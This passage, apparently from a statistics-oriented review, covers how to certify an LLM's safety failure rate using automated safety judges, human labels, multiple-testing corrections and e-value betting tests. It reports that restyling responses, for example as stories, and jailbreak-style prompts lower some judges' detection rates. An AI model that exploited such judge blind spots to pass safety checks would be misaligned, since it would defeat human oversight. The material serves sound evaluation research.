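Measurements of safety judges show instability similar to that found in multiple-choice reasoning. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. They had another LLM rewrite each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label 99% to 100% of the time, so the rewriting hardly ever changed whether a response was harmful. The story style had the largest effect on the judges.

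| Judge | TPR, original | TPR, story | FPR, original | FPR, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |

With 50 responses of each kind, one response changes a rate by two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise. But TPR and FPR both fell for three of the four judges, and both changes increase the risk of false certification. Suppose an evaluator calibrates WildGuard on ordinary responses and then tests a model that writes stories and fails 10% of the time. WildGuard would flag 14.2% of the responses, which the correction would convert to an estimated failure rate of 2.6%. The evaluator would see nothing wrong, because the flag rate is above the calibrated FPR of 12%.

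*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers more models and prompts. It tests four judges on 6,642 human-labelled outputs from four target models. The researchers submitted 100 harmful requests, either unchanged or through one of four methods for getting past a model's refusals. To compare models, they balanced the data so that half of each group was harmful. On the unchanged requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B's outputs to 58% for those of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Because the data were balanced, these accuracies correspond to a TPR − FPR of −0.10 and 0.16. The negative value violates the assumption that TPR exceeds FPR.

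Judge performance also depended on the type of prompt. JailJudge, another of the four judges, gives scores, so the paper measured how often it scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one. On Llama's outputs, this ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the method, while random guessing would give 50%.

For these figures, people labelled only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the figures don't estimate TPR and FPR for ordinary use. The results show that a judge's errors on difficult outputs depend on the model and the prompt, but judges could still be useful on a random sample. In the paper, keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, but a certificate based on those requests would apply only to them.

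Even rewording an answer can change a judge's score. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models, which screen text for safety, scored paraphrases differently, and that smaller models varied more. Outside safety, Ravikumar tested an LLM judge that decided whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It was wrong on 2% of films, 8% of local businesses and 22% of toys.

A judge's overall TPR can change with the mix of outputs, even if its TPR on each kind of output stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures in short answers and 60% in long ones. If one in seven failures in the calibration sample is in a long answer, its overall TPR is 90%. If five in seven of the tested model's failures are in long answers, the TPR falls to 70%, which raises the probability of false certification to 44% in the running example.

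### Several outputs per prompt

Evaluators often sample several outputs per prompt. These outputs, like prompts written from one template, are not independent, so the formula p(1 − p)/n_J understates the variance of the flag rate.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) found this kind of clustering in a safety judge's mistakes. On the 20 prompts hardest to get harmful output from, almost all the judge's flags were false. The false positive rate was about 1.4% of a prompt's outputs, but it varied by prompt.

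A cluster-robust variance treats each prompt as a unit. Suppose there are K prompts, prompt k supplies m_k outputs and the judge flags f_k of them. With F as the overall flag rate, prompt k has f_k − m_k·F more flags than expected. Different prompts are independent, so the squares of these excesses add up:

Var(F) ≈ K/(K − 1) × Σ(f_k − m_k·F)² / n_J²

Suppose there are eight prompts with five outputs each. The judge flags all five outputs for one prompt, three for another and none for the other six, so F = 8/40 = 20%. At that rate, each prompt would have one flagged output, so the excesses are 4 and 2 for the first two prompts and −1 for each of the other six. Their squares add up to 26. The variance is 8/7 × 26/1,600 = 0.0186, which gives a standard error of 13.6 percentage points. The ordinary formula, which treats all outputs as independent, gives 6.3 points. The 40 outputs therefore estimate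 F about as precisely as nine independent outputs would.

In the running example, suppose the judged sample consists of ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on the same prompt. An evaluator who ignores the correlation falsely certifies a borderline model about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Clustering in the calibration sample has a larger effect, because the FPR estimate contributes most of the variance. If the 500 acceptable outputs come from 50 prompts, with the same correlation, ignoring it raises the false certification rate to about 22%, even when the judged outputs are independent.

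The same method works for the calibration sample. Suppose prompt g supplies n1_g failures, of which the judge flags a_g, and n0_g acceptable outputs, of which it flags b_g. The prompt's effect on the estimated converted threshold is

w_g = α·(a_g − TPR·n1_g)/n1 + (1 − α)·(b_g − FPR·n0_g)/n0.

With G calibration prompts, G/(G − 1) × Σw_g² replaces the last two terms of V. The two samples should use different prompts, because sharing prompts would make their errors dependent. The variance estimate is again unreliable if there are few prompts or if the flags come from only a few of them.

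Repeated runs of the judge on the same output are not independent. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each test answer and averaged the verdicts for each question, because counting each run separately would have overstated the sample size.

The simplest solution is to draw one output per prompt. If the prompts are independent, the outputs are too, and the exact binomial bounds remain valid. Additional outputs per prompt add limited information. If outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited outputs from 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 2,000 independent outputs.

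### Errors and disagreement in the human labels

Feng and colleagues assume that each output has one fixed correct label. Real labellers overlook failures, and they disagree about borderline cases.

Overlooking failures is the more dangerous labelling mistake. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5%, but labellers miss a fifth of the failures. In a random sample, about 1% of the outputs they label acceptable are then failures. The judge flags most of these, and the evaluator counts each correct flag as a false alarm, so the estimated FPR rises from 2% to 2.9%. With the running example's sample sizes, the test then certifies this model about 30% of the time.

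In a sense the test is working correctly, because it compares α with the rate at which people would label this model's outputs as failures, which is only 4%. The human-only test and PPI++ have the same problem, since no method based on these labels can detect failures that the labellers consistently miss. Wrongly labelling acceptable outputs as failures mostly delays certification. If labellers do this to 2% of acceptable outputs, a model with a true failure rate of 5% has a labelled failure rate of 6.9%.

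High agreement rates may not be good enough for strict thresholds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 labels from outside workers and agreed with 95% of them. The 5% disagreement rate equals the safety threshold in the running example, and with a sample of only 90, the true rate could be about 10%. Ravikumar relabelled 59 items and reproduced 94.9% of the original labels.

Labels can also depend on the judge. Ravikumar's original labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the labels. In an earlier round, the matching program under test had chosen which catalogue entries the labeller saw, so its misses were hidden and it appeared to find every true match. Ravikumar discarded those labels. In safety grading, labels that follow the judge's verdicts would inflate the estimated TPR.

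When reasonable people disagree about what counts as a failure, the evaluator has to say whose judgment defines it, such as the majority of three trained labellers or one labeller picked at random. These definitions can give different failure rates for the same model, so the calibration labels must follow the definition in the claim. Lee and colleagues suggest that the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments when opinions differ systematically. If a few people do all the labelling, each person's habits affect many outputs, so the outputs each person labels form another kind of cluster. To find out how many failures the first labellers missed, experts can relabel a random part of the sample, including outputs those labellers accepted.

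### Checking with fresh labels

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the tested model's outputs and compare the judge's error rates on that sample with the calibration estimates. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates for each model before deciding to share calibration data. But a modest sample can easily miss a dangerous change. Among 500 outputs from a borderline model, about 25 are failures. A one-sided comparison at the 5% level would detect a drop in TPR from 90% to 70% roughly 60% of the time, and a drop in FPR from 2% to 1% only about a third of the time. Fiedler therefore requires the interval for the difference in error rates to include zero before calibration data are shared, but does not treat this as proof that sharing is safe.

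The check also needs fresh labels, which reduces the benefit of reusing old ones. With this judge and a model that fails 3% of the time, PPI++ needs about 370 fresh labels for 90% power. That is fewer than the 500 in this inadequate check, and PPI++ doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are stable. Reuse makes more sense once a developer has measured the judge on several versions of a model and knows how much the judge's error rates usually vary. If people review every flag from the tested model, only the judge's TPR has to carry over from the calibration data.

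Evaluators should also compare error rates by subgroup, such as topic, language, answer length and style. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the judge's score separately within each group and combining the results. FPR is relatively easy to adjust because nearly all of a safe model's outputs are acceptable, so the evaluator can weight each group's FPR by the group's share of the judged sample. The evaluator can't weight TPR this way, because nobody knows how the tested model's failures are divided among the groups. A cautious evaluator can use the lowest group TPR, since the overall TPR can't be lower than that for any mix of failures, but each group then needs enough labelled failures.

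### How far the error rates can move

Since no check can prove that the error rates are unchanged, a certificate should state how large a change would overturn it. If TPR on the tested model is lower than the calibration estimate by d_T and FPR is lower by d_F, the correct rejection threshold is lower by α·d_T + (1 − α)·d_F. With the margin held fixed, the certificate survives as long as

α·d_T + (1 − α)·d_F < c − observed flag rate.

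In the running example, c is 5.30%. The following calculation changes one rate at a time.

| Flags in 10,000 outputs | Estimated failure rate | Overturned if TPR is below | Overturned if FPR is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.4% | 84% | 1.7% |
| 450 | 2.8% | 74% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.1% | 44% | No possible value |

A model with 500 flags passes the test, but that result holds only if FPR is within about a third of a percentage point of the estimate. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, changing the style of the responses moved FPR by six to eight percentage points, although those judges started with much higher false positive rates. With 300 flags, no change in FPR alone would overturn the result, but changes in both TPR and FPR could, for example if TPR fell to 70% and FPR to zero.

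An evaluator can also build an allowance into the test before the judge grades the model. Allowing for a TPR up to ten points lower and an FPR up to half a point lower reduces c from 5.30% to 4.32%. The test keeps its approximate 5% limit for any change within that range. A model with a 2% failure rate still has about an 80% chance of passing, but the chance for a model with a 3% failure rate falls from 84% to about 31%. Measurements on earlier versions are the best basis for choosing the allowance. Without them, the evaluator is mostly guessing how much protection it provides.

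## Choosing judges, testing several models and stopping early

The tests described so far assume that the evaluator fixes the judge, the model and the sample sizes before seeing any results. But evaluators often compare several judges and keep the best, test a dozen models, or stop labelling once the results look good. Each of these choices gives a borderline model more than one chance to pass, so the 5% limit on false certification no longer holds.

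### Picking the best-looking judge

Suppose five judges each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and make their mistakes independently. An evaluator runs all five on the running example's calibration sample, which contains 60 failures and 500 acceptable outputs, and picks the judge that flags the most failures. A single judge flags 54 of the 60 failures on average, but the chosen one averages about 56.6, which gives an estimated TPR of 94.3%. This raises c from 5.30% to about 5.53%. The chosen judge's true TPR is still 90%, so the probability of false certification rises from about 3% to almost 6%.

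The effect is larger when most of the uncertainty comes from TPR. The next calculation assumes that the judges never flag acceptable outputs and that the evaluator knows this.

| Judges compared | Average estimated TPR of the judge picked | False certification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 6% |
| 5 | 94.3% | about 20% |
| 10 | 95.5% | about 28% |

Real judges share many of their mistakes, so their estimates differ less and the inflation is smaller. Picking the judge with the lowest estimated FPR instead lowers c and makes safe models less likely to pass, because the best of five would flag six or seven of the 500 acceptable outputs rather than ten. The most dangerous practice is to run the whole test with every judge and report the one that certifies the model. With five judges, that could raise a 5% risk of certifying an unsafe model to as much as 25%.

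A judge given a new prompt counts as a new judge. Feng and colleagues compared two single prompts with a combination of several on the Jigsaw comments, and the combination had a higher TPR and a lower FPR. An evaluator who made that comparison on the calibration sample and then reused the sample in the test would introduce the same bias.

### Separate data or a correction

Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on a separate validation set. If the evaluator has to reuse the calibration sample, they recommend a standard correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. In the example with five judges that never raise false alarms, running the variance-corrected test at 1% instead of 5% lowers the risk from 20% to about 6%.

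The correction also works with the exact test based on three bounds. The lower bounds for TPR and FPR must hold for all five judges, so each gets an error level of 0.02/5 = 0.004. The bound for the flag rate can keep its level of 0.01, because only the chosen judge grades the judged sample. If the chosen judge has the running example's counts, the limit falls from 433 flags to about 398. Using half of the human labels to choose the judge and the other half to calibrate it would lower the limit further, to about 375, so correcting is better here unless the evaluator has older labels good enough for choosing a judge.

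Zhu and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the error from choosing among C candidates with n validation labels grows at most in proportion to √(log C / n). Going from five candidates to 42, the size of one of their lists, raises this limit by a factor of about 1.5. Another option is to keep all the judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a panel of 38 judges predicted the correct labels in JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, better than nine judges picked as the most accurate in their model families.

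In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to choosing a judge's prompt. Their judge screens inputs for attacks, and they want its missed-attack rate (1 − TPR) to be below a set limit. They generate 20 prompts from training data, compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each on separate data, and choose the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs. Dividing a total error of 0.10 among the 20 prompts gives each 0.005. Certifying a missed-attack rate below 10% then requires at least 51 attacks with none missed, compared with 22 for a single prompt fixed in advance.

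In four of 12 settings, none of the 20 prompts passed. A second procedure writes new prompts in response to earlier certification results. Ordinary Bonferroni doesn't cover this, because the candidates depend on the certification data. The procedure therefore limits how much the prompt writer learns about those data. It certified a prompt in each of the 12 settings, and every certified prompt stayed within its limit on test data. But one of these prompts blocked 42% of harmless inputs. A judge with an FPR that high would be useless for certifying a low failure rate, even with a guaranteed TPR.

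Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, select a threshold in the same way. A compressed medical model makes a decision only if its confidence margin exceeds the threshold, and sends other cases to the full model. They want the two models to disagree on at most 5% of the compressed model's decisions. They compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each of 50 thresholds, at an error level of 0.10/50 = 0.002, and use the lowest threshold that passes.

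A single threshold fixed in advance would need at least 45 decisions without a disagreement, and 50 thresholds need 122. The strictest version of the procedure also corrects for two types of decision and two compression methods, which makes 200 comparisons and raises the minimum to 149. Bonferroni therefore requires fairly few extra decisions, even for long lists. But the list must not come from the certification data. The paper's main results break this rule, so its formal guarantee covers only a second version, which uses 250 decisions to set the thresholds and 996 others to certify them.

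Badshah and colleagues find the correction too strict for their abstaining judge, because neighboring cutoffs accept almost the same outputs. In their experiments, choosing a cutoff without the correction also kept the error rate within its limit. This is some evidence, though not a guarantee, that selection does little harm when the candidates are nearly identical. Separate judges can differ much more than neighboring cutoffs do.

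### Several categories, models or versions

It makes sense for a safety policy to set a separate threshold for each hazard category, such as weapons or self-harm, because a low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one category. When Lazem and Teahan used one threshold for all decisions, one model's rejections disagreed with the full model's decisions 17.4% of the time, although the overall target was 5%.

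If the evaluator certifies the model only when every category passes, each test can use the full level ζ. A certificate is false when at least one category is at or above its threshold, and that category's test passes with probability at most ζ. Requiring the other tests to pass can only make certification less likely. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) splits its error level between the tests for two risks, although both must pass. The split gives two bounds that hold at the same time, which is useful for reporting them, but the joint decision doesn't require it.

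Requiring every category to pass lowers the overall power. If each of ten independent tests has 84% power, a safe model passes all ten only 17% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 99% power.

However, if the evaluator certifies whichever categories or models pass, the chance of at least one false certificate can grow with the number of tests. With ten borderline models and independent tests at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Testing each model at 0.5% instead (Bonferroni's correction) keeps it at or below 5%. For the human-only test, this raises the minimum number of clean outputs per model from 59 to 104.

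Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. It orders the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with ζ/K, the second with ζ/(K − 1), and so on until one exceeds its cutoff. *StepCOPS* (2026) gives an example with 24 candidate systems, each tested for whether it meets a minimum score. Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.0021 certifies nine of them. Holm's method also certifies the tenth, because its p-value of 0.0029 is below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The tenth system has the highest certified minimum score, so the choice of method changes which system the evaluator would deploy.

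Whether to correct for testing several models depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A customer who uses one model, chosen without regard to the results, may care only about the 5% risk for that model. Lazem and Teahan give their guarantee separately for each of eleven models. A developer who tests twenty models and releases one that passed needs the correction.

Testing successive versions of a model creates the same problem. Suppose a developer tests each new version on fresh data at the 5% significance level, but every version's true failure rate is exactly at the 5% safety threshold. The chance that at least one version has passed is 23% after five versions, 40% after ten and more than half after 14, and it approaches 100% as the developer keeps testing new versions.

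If the number of attempts is known in advance, the evaluator can divide ζ by it. Otherwise, attempt k can use ζ/(k(k + 1)), since these levels never add up to more than ζ. For the human-only test at α = 5%, the first attempt needs 72 outputs without a failure, the second 94 and the tenth 151. Each attempt also needs new prompts, because the developer may have trained the new version on the failures found in the last test.

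### One calibration sample for many models

Models tested with the same calibration sample share its errors, so an unlucky sample can let many of them pass at once. The next calculation considers 20 borderline models, each with 10,000 judged outputs, and otherwise uses the running example. For simplicity, it assumes the TPR estimate is correct, so calibration error comes only from the FPR estimate.

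| | Separate calibration samples | One shared sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false certificates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 38% | about 10% |
| Average number when there is at least one | 1.2 | about 5 |
| Chance of ten or more | practically zero | a little under 2% |

The average is the same either way, but a regulator may consider ten unsafe models approved at once much worse than ten isolated mistakes. The 5% limit on each test does not distinguish between them.

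Bonferroni's correction still limits the chance of any false certificate, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. With the exact test, all the models share one lower bound for TPR and one for FPR, so these bounds keep their levels of 0.02 and only the 0.01 for the judged samples has to be divided by 20. This lowers the limit for each model from 433 flags to about 413, whereas dividing all three levels by 20 would lower it to about 355. The bounds can be shared only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

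### Stopping when the results look good

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators like to check results after each batch and stop as soon as the model passes. Under the three plans for the human-only test at α = 5%, a model passes with no failures in 59 outputs, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124. Each plan is valid only if chosen in advance.

Suppose the evaluator starts with the first plan and moves on to the next whenever the model fails the current one. A borderline model has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 outputs. It has a 2.6% chance of first passing at 93, which requires exactly one failure in the first 59 outputs and none in the next 34. The chance of first passing at 124 is another 1.8%, so its total chance of passing is about 9%.

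More checks further raise the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to make this error eventually.

Clinical trials often have a few planned checks, each with a stricter cutoff than a single test would use. A test based on e-values is more flexible because it remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. An e-value is a number calculated from the data. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, by Markov's inequality, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

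An e-process is a sequence of such numbers, updated as data arrive. Its average value when the evaluator stops is still at most 1 under any stopping rule that uses only the data seen so far. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once. Under this inequality, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/ζ is at most ζ. The evaluator can therefore check after every output and certify the model as soon as the e-process reaches 20.

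### A betting test for the failure rate

A simple e-process comes from imaginary bets that the model is safe. The evaluator starts with $1 and, before each output, chooses a stake s between 0 and 1/(1 − α). People then label the output.

- If it is acceptable, the evaluator's money is multiplied by 1 + sα.
- If it is a failure, the money is multiplied by 1 − s(1 − α).

For a model with failure rate R, the average multiplier is

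(1 − R)(1 + sα) + R(1 − s(1 − α)) = 1 + s(α − R).

This is at most 1 if R is α or higher, so betting that an unsafe model is safe has no expected profit. If R is below α, the money tends to grow, provided the stake isn't too large. The evaluator certifies the model when the money reaches $20.

The best constant stake for a model expected to fail at rate r is (α − r)/(α(1 − α)). An acceptable output then multiplies the money by (1 − r)/(1 − α), and a failure multiplies it by r/α. Zhou and colleagues use the same likelihood ratios in their simplest test, but they bet in the opposite direction because they want to find groups of prompts on which a model performs badly. Their auditor can choose prompts adaptively, so passing such an audit gives no evidence about the average failure rate.

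With α = 5% and r = 1%, an acceptable output multiplies the money by 1.042 and a failure divides it by five. The money reaches $20 after 73 clean outputs, compared with 59 in the fixed-size test, and each failure adds about 39 outputs to the total. But a failure doesn't end this test, and a model that fails 1% of the time passes after about 122 outputs on average. If the model fails 3% of the time, the money would usually shrink with this stake. With a stake designed for 3%, that model passes after about 615 labels on average, while the fixed-size test needs 833 for 90% power. The evaluator may change the stake during the test, using only past results.

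General-purpose methods for continuous checking can be much less efficient. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence interval that holds at every sample size, and testing stops once the interval is entirely on one side of the threshold. The interval's width doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so at α = 5% certifying a model would take about 1,220 clean outputs.

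The evaluator can also bet on the judge's flags. In the running example, the lower bounds for TPR and FPR put the converted threshold at 4.83%. The evaluator can use it in place of α, treat flags as failures, and certify the model when the money reaches $100. The bets then use the 0.01 error level for the judged sample, and the total risk stays at or below 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which a monitor valid at any stopping time depends on calibration data, so its guarantee holds only with high probability over the calibration sample. Stopping the judge early saves little money, though, because judged outputs are cheap.

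### Betting with both human and judge labels

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, show how to use the judge to save human labels in a betting test. The judge labels every output, and people label each one with a known probability π. If people don't label an output, the evaluator uses the multiplier for the judge's label. If they do, the multiplier is

judge's multiplier + (human multiplier − judge's multiplier)/π.

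Dividing by π compensates for the outputs that people did not label, so on average the multiplier equals the one that human labels alone would give. As with PPI, the judge's errors therefore don't affect the test's validity. The multipliers for α = 5%, π = 10% and a stake of 0.08 are as follows.

| Judge | Human label | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | None, or acceptable | 1.004 |
| Flagged | None, or failure | 0.924 |
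| Flagged | Acceptable | 1.724 |
| Not flagged | Failure | 0.204 |

A missed failure multiplies the evaluator's money by about one fifth. With a larger stake or a smaller π, this multiplier could be negative, which would make the test invalid. Csillag and colleagues therefore require π to be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest multipliers that a label can give before the adjustment. Here the minimum π is just under 8%. People must also choose the outputs at random, and the evaluator must fix the stake and π before seeing each output's human label.

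With a judge that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a model that fails 3% of the time passes after about 3,500 judged outputs and 350 human labels on average, compared with 615 labels without the judge. PPI++ needs about 370 labels for 90% power in the same case, but its guarantee is only approximate. The reduction is smaller for safer models. At a failure rate of 1%, the judge lowers the average from 122 human labels to about 100. Even a perfect judge couldn't lower the average much below 3/α, or 60 labels, because the stake can't be much larger than π.

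Csillag and colleagues also prove that the e-value grows nearly as fast as if people had labelled every output, provided the judge's labels are close enough to the human ones. In one experiment, they monitored a model that predicts forest types, with true labels for only about 0.5% of the data. Their null hypothesis was that the error rate was acceptable, so a large e-value raised an alarm. Certification uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the error rate is too high. When they gradually corrupted the data, their method raised the alarm much sooner than one that used only the labelled data. Treating the predictions as true labels raised the alarm too early, before the error rate had exceeded its limit.

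The evaluator may also replace or retrain the judge during the test, as long as each judge is chosen using only earlier outputs. This avoids the selection problem without a separate sample or a correction, because a judge chosen for lucky results on earlier outputs is no more likely to be lucky on later ones.

*CELEUS* (2026) lets the evaluator choose which outputs to label next, favoring those whose predicted score is most likely to be wrong. It reached a target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated outputs than other methods. However, it selects from a fixed pool and then adds an allowance for the difference between the pool and the population. For a pool of 10,000 outputs and an error level of 0.025, the allowance is about 1.5 percentage points, which is too large for testing a 1% threshold.
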